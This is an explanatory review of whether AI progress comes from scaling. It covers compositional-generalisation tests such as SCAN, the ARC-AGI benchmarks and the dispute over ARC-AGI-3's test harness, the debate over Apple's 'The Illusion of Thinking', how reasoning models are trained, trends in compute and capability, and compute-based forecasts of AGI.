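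A network may also have a good representation and use it only some of the time. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form representations from information in a prompt and then fail to use them when needed. Asking whether a model "has" a world model therefore leaves out most of what researchers want to know, such as which facts it represents, which tasks use them, and how far conditions can differ from the training data before it loses track of those facts.

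For the argument about scaling, the most useful measure would be the number of different tasks on which a model's answers change correctly when researchers edit one fact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a small scale by replacing one concept with another, such as France with China, and asking for the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 such trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 with a stronger edit. They did not repeat these trials across a range of model sizes. On the questions with an unstated step, the success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Three models are too few to show a trend, and the lens may suit some of them better than others.

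## Whether learned representations carry over to unfamiliar problems

The taxi model often failed to track its location on rides much longer than those in its training data. Researchers have tested for similar failures with invented languages, puzzles and unsolved mathematics. It is hard to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar, because outsiders can rarely check what a large model was trained on.

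### "Jump" without "jump twice"

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this idea into a test for networks. A network has to translate commands in an artificial language, SCAN, into series of actions. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 commands. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins the two parts. Anyone who knows what each word contributes can carry out every command in the language.

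Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of small recurrent network, each with one or two layers of up to 400 units. The table gives the best result on each test.

| What the training data left out | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

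In the last test, the networks practised "jump" alone about 10,000 times and learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions.

The vectors in one network help explain the failure. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The nearest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not placed "jump" near the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

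One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks were recombining familiar pieces and had not learned a rule.

The "jump" test is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni accepted this and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 different examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the verb, but they needed far more examples than a person presumably would.

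The problem also appeared outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate English into French and included the sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times in the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

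In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed to measure. They proposed translating actions into commands instead, and models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this reverse task. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of words that a network had already learned to combine, so a poor vector for a new word could not explain a failure.

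These networks were all tiny and were trained only on the test's own language, so their failures are weak evidence about large models trained on ordinary text. But they do show that a network can be nearly perfect on randomly chosen test cases and still fail almost completely on other cases that follow the same rules.

### Practice at learning new words

Six years later, Lake and Baroni showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard transformer could pass the "jump" test if they trained it differently. In ordinary training, a word keeps the same meaning throughout, but their method gives each training episode its own small language, in which the same words may mean something different. The network receives some example commands with their outputs and has to work out the meanings from them to carry out a new command. After training,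 its weights stay fixed.

They compared the network with 25 people, who learned an invented language from 14 examples. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeated the preceding word's circle three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. People gave the correct output for new commands 80.7% of the time, and the network, which had only about 1.4 million parameters, 82.4%. When the output had to be longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

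Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network on human-like mistakes, at about the rate that people made them, which makes its close match with people less impressive. The more important result is that the network from the most successful training run was always right when it chose its most probable answer.

On SCAN's "jump" test, the same transformer design got 99.27% of commands wrong after ordinary training and 0.22% wrong after the new training. The new training therefore solved a problem that replacing recurrent networks with transformers had not, and it did so without adding symbolic components. This is good evidence against the view that a network can be systematic only if its designers build in operations over variables.

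However, the network got every command wrong on SCAN's test of longer sequences, and every sentence wrong on three tests of unfamiliar sentence structures from another collection. Its training had made it good at learning new words, but it had not practised handling longer sequences of this kind. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the particular words and combinations are new, but can't extend a standard network's abilities further. They also report preliminary experiments suggesting that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4.

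A supporter of scaling could reply that internet text already provides this kind of training, because writers constantly introduce new names and terms and then use them in new sentences. On this view, a large model trains on millions of small examples of how to learn a new word. How well this works would depend on how varied the examples are.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran experiments with images in which they varied the quantity of data, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations that the training data covered. Greater variety improved the networks' ability to handle new combinations, but simply adding data did not. With enough combinations in the training data, the networks learned to represent an object as the sum of separate parts, such as a colour and a shape.

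A small example shows why such sums are useful. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. If each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, then

blue sphere = blue cube + red sphere − red cube

A network that has seen red with every shape, and cubes in every colour, has seen 19 of the 100 combinations and can work out the other 81 this way. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and DINO, two widely used pre-trained vision models, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from reliable, which suggests the models had only partly learned this structure.

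The earlier SCAN experiments fit this result. Lake and Baroni kept training at 100,000 steps and raised the share of SCAN's commands used in training from 1% to 4%. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose from about 5% to 93%. Larger collections of text or images are usually more varied too, so ordinary scaling increases both size and variety. But adding only more of the same kind of data should improve performance on unfamiliar combinations much less.

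### Chollet's definition and the ARC tasks

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than skill at a given task, since developers can produce any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet's formal definition accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn, how much those tasks differ from its experience, and how much knowledge and practice it needed. If two programs play a card game equally well, but one needed 100 practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, provided that it didn't start with more knowledge of cards.

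He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure this. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes its tasks as visual analogies. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies that rule to a new grid. For example, if every pair shows several shapes on the left and only the largest on the right, the solver should delete all but the largest shape from the new grid. The rule changes from task to task, and the tasks don't require language or school knowledge.

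ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games instead. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is by playing. These are the main results since 2025, with all the ARC-AGI-3 scores from the standard test software:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
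| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model at release | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human, not only on whether it finishes the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level earns (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. If the human figure is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets 1%. At the test's release, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. That standard is demanding, since somebody who needs 40% more actions than that player gets only 51%. People solved all the environments, but OpenAI estimates that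 the average human tester would score 48%.

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90% on these games, and was struck that GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% despite doing well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. But that was about 18 times the 0.43% that GPT-5.5 had scored three months earlier, and two months later GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high again. A low score on a new version of ARC has therefore been a poor guide to what models will soon be able to do.

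### The dispute over the test software

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each state of the game and carries out its moves. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

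The organisers had a good reason for using a plain harness. In an earlier experiment that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness tailored to it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score mostly reflected the harness builders' work. But keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about any game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

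When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published results for both methods in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores are for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

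With the adapter, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, Astra did better at the lowest setting than at the highest setting on the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra evidently could learn nearly all of these games, and much of its difficulty on the standard harness came from having to decide what to write down for later.

The standard harness is still fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two methods. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

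IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although users complained of faults. The importance of this score depends on the harness, since it would be a gain of 37 percentage points on the standard harness but only 0.1 points with the adapter.

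### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they began to win. Measured by actions, Astra learned the games with less practice than people did, which is close to what Chollet's definition requires.

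Astra also kept precise notes in its own shorthand. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and its direction. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to fight guards and predict where patrols would go. In 2020, Marcus had called for up-to-date records of this sort and doubted that they would emerge from larger datasets. Astra's notes suggest that he was right about their usefulness, but they are also evidence against his doubt, though the standard harness encourages a model to write things down.

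ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. Jobs and scientific projects have none of these features. Aguilera Briones raises a related objection to the whole approach, that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn the rules of a small closed world by acting in it, which earlier models almost entirely failed to do.

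The efficiency measure also ignores what a player learned beforehand, because it counts only the actions taken within a game. People bring years of experience to the test too, but they did not spend those years practising for ARC-AGI-3. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games so that it needs few actions in a new one, which Chollet calls "buying" part of the skill.

### What training for a test can buy

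A small model designed and trained specifically for the original ARC can score well on it with little computation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data. Its designers adapted it to grids and generated altered versions of the training examples. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks on the original ARC and about 17% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2.

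Cognizant fairly presents this as evidence that scale is not the only source of ability. But the model can only solve ARC puzzles, so a score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't show general intelligence, whatever the model's size. The drop to 17% also suggests that much of its skill was specific to ARC-AGI-1.

It is harder to tell how much of this happens in general-purpose models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, for instance by rewarding it for exploring and discovering rules. Nothing shows that Anthropic trained on the test's actual games, and ARC Prize credits the model's score to better reasoning.

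Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is a set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning keeps private, so developers could not study it. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular kind of puzzle, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also resembles the SCAN results, in which networks did well on familiar pieces but badly on some new combinations of them.

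Training on similar puzzles can be legitimate if it teaches a model to explore and to revise its guesses, because the benefit may extend to many other tasks. Testing the model on something that the training did not target can show whether it does. *PotARCin* (2026) takes this approach with the original ARC tasks, now that leading models solve nearly all of them. It tests whether a model that gives the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. For example, someone who understands the rule "keep only the largest shape" should be able to use it for more than the one test question.

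### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that a tester can make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

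The models solved the smaller versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to write less reasoning. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Sceptics took this as proof that the models had only been imitating reasoning.

Critics replied that the scoring was at fault. The models had to write out every move, and at about ten tokens a move the solution for 15 discs would take some 328,000 tokens, more than they could produce. A model that understood the puzzle but stopped early because the answer was too long would score zero. When critics asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one.

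A second puzzle had cases with no solution. Several pairs, each an actor and an agent, have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot all cross, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to such cases as failures.

These objections account for the largest cases, but the models also failed on some puzzles that had solutions well within the output limit. Occasional slips may explain some of these failures. If a model knows the procedure and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs in 97% of attempts, with 10 discs in 36% and with 12 discs in fewer than 2%. Its success rate collapses even though its accuracy per move stays the same, much as steady gains in accuracy per digit can look like a sudden leap in arithmetic. The Tower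 of Hanoi results therefore mainly measure how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure, which matters in practice but is different from whether it has learned the procedure.

The river puzzle is more relevant to unfamiliar problems. Models that could write long, correct solutions to the Tower of Hanoi failed on river crossings that take far fewer moves. The Apple researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of river crossings with more than two pairs, so the models had seen few in training. This would make the difference similar to the one between "tired" and "daxy". But the puzzles differ in more than familiarity, because the Tower of Hanoi follows a regular pattern, while a river crossing requires searching for a safe order.

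### Problems without a known answer

The answers to all of these tests are known, so a model may have trained on them or on something very similar. With unsolved mathematics problems, a model can't have trained on the answers, though it may still have trained on something similar. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the test's fixed budget, and more at greater cost.

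Solving two of the 68 Erdős problems, or about 3%, isn't comparable to scoring 3% on ARC. Ordinary people can solve ARC tasks in minutes, so a model that fails them lacks an ability most people have. Nobody had solved the Erdős problems, so the 66 failures show little about how the model differs from people. The two successes are much more informative, because the model couldn't have recalled proofs that nobody had written.

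Solving an open problem doesn't prove that the method was new. A mathematician or a model can do it by applying a published technique that nobody had thought to try, and some problems stay open mainly because few people have worked on them. Someone also has to search the literature, since a forgotten paper may contain the solution. To judge how far a model went beyond its training data, mathematicians would have to compare its proof with the most similar known proofs.

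Open problems are also less vulnerable to training aimed at the test. A developer can train a model to write proofs, but Epoch wants to measure that ability, and there are no answers to copy. The main limitation is that the result covers only mathematics, and Sutton's objection that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world applies here too. The set of usable problems will also shrink as they are solved, because later models may train on the published proofs.

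## Whether progress since 2024 counts as scaling

The systems that learned the ARC games and solved two of the Erdős problems are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Whether their success is also a success for scaling depends on what the word covers. People use it to mean:

- larger pre-training runs, with more parameters and more text, which is what Gwern and the scaling laws were about;
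- more computation of any kind, including reinforcement learning and inference compute;
- any progress that a large budget buys, including new methods that researchers find by running many experiments.

A developer can spend less on pre-training a model while spending more on reinforcement learning and far more on experiments, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

### How developers train reasoning models

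Developers start with a pre-trained language model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests. Sutskever described how the training then works in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model writes perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution. The program grades the solution, and training applies that grade to every step.

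One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two reach the right answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.25. GRPO also divides these numbers by the spread of the rewards. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it helps to start from a model that already gets some answers right.

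The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts in which it checks a result or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common. But this training is wasteful, because it rewards muddled working that ends in a lucky guess and gives even a very long solution only one grade.

### How accuracy grows with thinking time

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One showed how accuracy changed with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed how it changed with inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of the two graphs and added a later graph that covers both o1 and its successor, o3, on another version of AIME.

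| What increased | Increase | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | About 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | About 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | About 26% to 88% |

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 percentage points, and the same increase in reinforcement learning compute added about half as much. Ord concluded that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

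A developer can also use inference compute for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will include at least one correct solution 88% of the time. The developer still needs a way to identify the correct solution, and repeated attempts don't help if the model can never solve the problem.

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long chains of reasoning useful. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only a little more accurate. It gained much more from using about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but using 30 times as many tokens makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

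Ord concludes that inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem instead of making it more intelligent. This distinction seems too sharp, because a model that learns to use extra time has gained an ability. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), notes that reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

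### Whether reinforcement learning can keep growing

Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. But if it already costs as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord expected scaling reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further gains became expensive.

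His most pessimistic estimate is that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He reached it by combining the o1 and o3 graphs with earlier estimates of how much inference compute can replace pre-training, one of which came from board games. He calls the result an educated guess, and it shouldn't carry much weight.

Epoch AI agrees that extra inference compute often gives better value than extra reinforcement learning, but thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on limited data. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, a newer training method improved accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO. Ord's estimate is very sensitive to such changes. If the slope for reinforcement learning doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000.

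Epoch also expects high inference costs to be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. However, Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on tests and can be brittle elsewhere, so test results may overstate the fall.

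A separate question is whether models complete longer tasks only because they use more computation. Ord worries in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost of these tasks may be growing along with their length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* answers that cost should be compared with what a person would charge. Suppose an AI spends $5 on a task that a person would do for $100, and later $50 on one that a person would do for $1,000. Its spending has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost, so higher spending per unit of work doesn't explain the improvement.

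Using data from METR, Redwood Research found that this ratio had not risen across successive leading models. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, that length doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that models have improved in ways that higher spending per answer can't explain, at least on METR's mostly software-related tasks.

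### GPT-5 broke the pattern of larger training runs

Until GPT-5, OpenAI increased training computation about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, continuing the earlier pattern would have required a pre-training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations.

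Epoch's explanation is that developers had been spending about 100 times as much on pre-training as on later training. Reasoning methods then made later training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, keep later training at $2 million, and match the earlier performance. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the test.

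GPT-5 therefore wasn't the result of a larger pre-training run. Its final training run, including reinforcement learning, also used less computation, so GPT-5 counts as using more computation only if the total includes inference or experiments. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, which covers both experiments and final training runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed.

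The exception may not last. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-4.5, because once reinforcement learning is a large share of training, scaling it means scaling the total computation. Epoch AI also pointed out that "training compute" is hard to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the large one.

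GPT-4.5 was not clearly a failure of pre-training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, all released within eight months, to estimate how much test results improve with pre-training computation alone. GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much computation as GPT-4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. But training methods improved in the nearly two years between the two models, so GPT-4.5 should have beaten a trend based only on computation. The result shows that larger runs still improved models, but other methods improved them more for the same money.

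### What the Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis that separated reasoning models from other models, the gain was 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the others (Epoch AI).

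The scores of individual models are more informative about the cause:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by giving the pre-trained network behind V3 further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The two models share their pre-training, so R1's 6.6-point gain over V3 came from the later training and the longer answers that it made useful. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, that gain would have taken more than a year. GPT-4.5, the strongest non-reasoning model in Epoch's series, scored 5 points lower than o1, which came out two months earlier.

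The estimated speed-up came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models can't explain all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning, longer answers and more inference compute arrived within a few months of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Progress sped up on three of the study's four measures. Those three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

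Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose practice problems that resemble public tests. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. If he is right, the index overstates how much general ability has grown.

The index also doesn't show how much of the progress came from computation and how much from better methods. That split depends on how much better methods are estimated to improve efficiency. Suppose a developer uses five times as much training computation in a year, which is Epoch AI's growth rate for the largest runs. If better methods make each unit of computation three times as effective, the combined gain is 15-fold, and computation accounts for 59% of it on a logarithmic scale. If they make it ten times as effective,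 computation's share falls to 41%, and most of the year's progress would count as research rather than scaling.

### "We have but one internet"

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*. He said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he called its text "the fossil fuel of AI". The Decoder notes that data, unlike oil, can be copied, so the limit is probably how much more a model can learn from the same text.

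Under the compute-optimal rule, parameters and data grow at the same rate, so each new generation on OpenAI's old pattern, with 100 times as much computation, would need ten times as much text. Starting from LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens, the next generation would need 300 trillion and the one after that 3,000 trillion, but nobody expects people to write ten times as much every few years.

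Sutskever listed agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible ways forward. Synthetic text adds little if a model only rephrases its training data. But if a model makes many attempts at a hard problem and a program confirms that one is correct, the developer has a new worked solution to train on. Inference compute can therefore produce training data, though mainly in subjects where a program can check the answer.

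By November 2025, Sutskever was calling the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that had given way to an age of research. He didn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and he thought the most basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people. Companies had liked pre-training because it was low-risk, since more data and computation reliably gave a better model. He said he wouldn't even describe the growing use of reinforcement learning as scaling, and asked whether developers could use their computation more productively.

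Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it benefits if ideas matter more than computing power. But he also cited useful historical evidence, recalling that the 2012 ImageNet winner used two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. When Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after it had worked at increasing sizes, Sutskever agreed.

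Others think progress has not slowed. Epoch AI, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, judged that developers could probably overcome each of the likely obstacles to scaling until 2030, including the supply of data. The index also kept rising at about the same rate until at least mid-2026. This doesn't contradict Sutskever, who predicted the end of one recipe rather than the end of progress. But it shows that developers found productive uses for their computation without waiting for a new theory of generalisation.

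### Who can claim reasoning models

| Meaning of "scaling" | Does progress since 2024 count? | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs | Only partly | Critics who said pre-training would not be enough |
| More computation of any kind | Largely | Supporters of scaling |
| Anything a large budget buys | Almost by definition | None, since critics also expect well-funded research to succeed |

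Supporters of scaling can reasonably count progress since 2024 as scaling if they mean scaling computation in general. The accuracy of o1 rose steadily with computation, as they would expect, and reasoning models rely on the search and learning that Sutton recommended in 2019. The case is weaker for the strong scaling hypothesis, because researchers had to add a training stage with a different objective. GPT-4.5 also suggests that pre-training alone was a much more expensive way to get the same abilities.

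The 2015 review's forecast that representation learning would be combined with complex reasoning also came true in an important respect, because the models learned to reason instead of following hand-written rules. But the review got only the general direction right. It didn't predict training on checkable answers, and almost any successful reasoning system built on a neural network would have fitted its forecast.

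Critics were right that pre-training would need to be supplemented, but they have not shown that it had stopped working, and most of what was added was not what they had proposed. Reasoning models work without the built-in frameworks for time, space and causality that Marcus proposed, or the training on video that LeCun proposed. Marcus can fairly point out that the program grading the models' answers follows exact rules, though it is part of the training, not the finished model. Sutton's proposal came closest, since he had said that a learner needs rewards and a way to find out whether it is right. But these models start from human text, which he regards as the wrong foundation.

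## How these claims are used to argue about when AGI will come

Writers often use beliefs about scaling to argue about when AGI will come. Some extrapolate a measured trend to the point where they expect AGI, others argue that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, and many cite a famous scientist or a survey.

### Extending a trend

The extrapolation argument has three premises:

1. Some measure of AI, such as the computation used in training, has grown at a steady rate.
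2. A system that reaches a certain value on this measure will be an AGI.
3. The growth will continue until a system reaches that value.

If all three premises are true, the date of AGI follows by arithmetic. Premise 2 contains the belief about scaling, and it is false if AGI also needs something the measure leaves out.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential early version, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She asked how much computation it would take with the methods of 2020 to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her reference points came from biology. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The highest, about 10^41 operations, is the total computation of all the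 nervous systems in evolutionary history.

Most of her estimates lie in between and concern neural networks about as powerful as a brain. Training one takes F × D × H operations, where F is the number of operations per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is how many seconds of experience the network needs before it gets feedback on its performance. The table uses illustrative round numbers, 10^16 for F and 10^14 for D. The last column assumes that the largest training runs start at 10^25 operations and grow fivefold a year.

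| H | Computation needed | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^30 | 7 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10^33 | 11 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10^37 | 18 |

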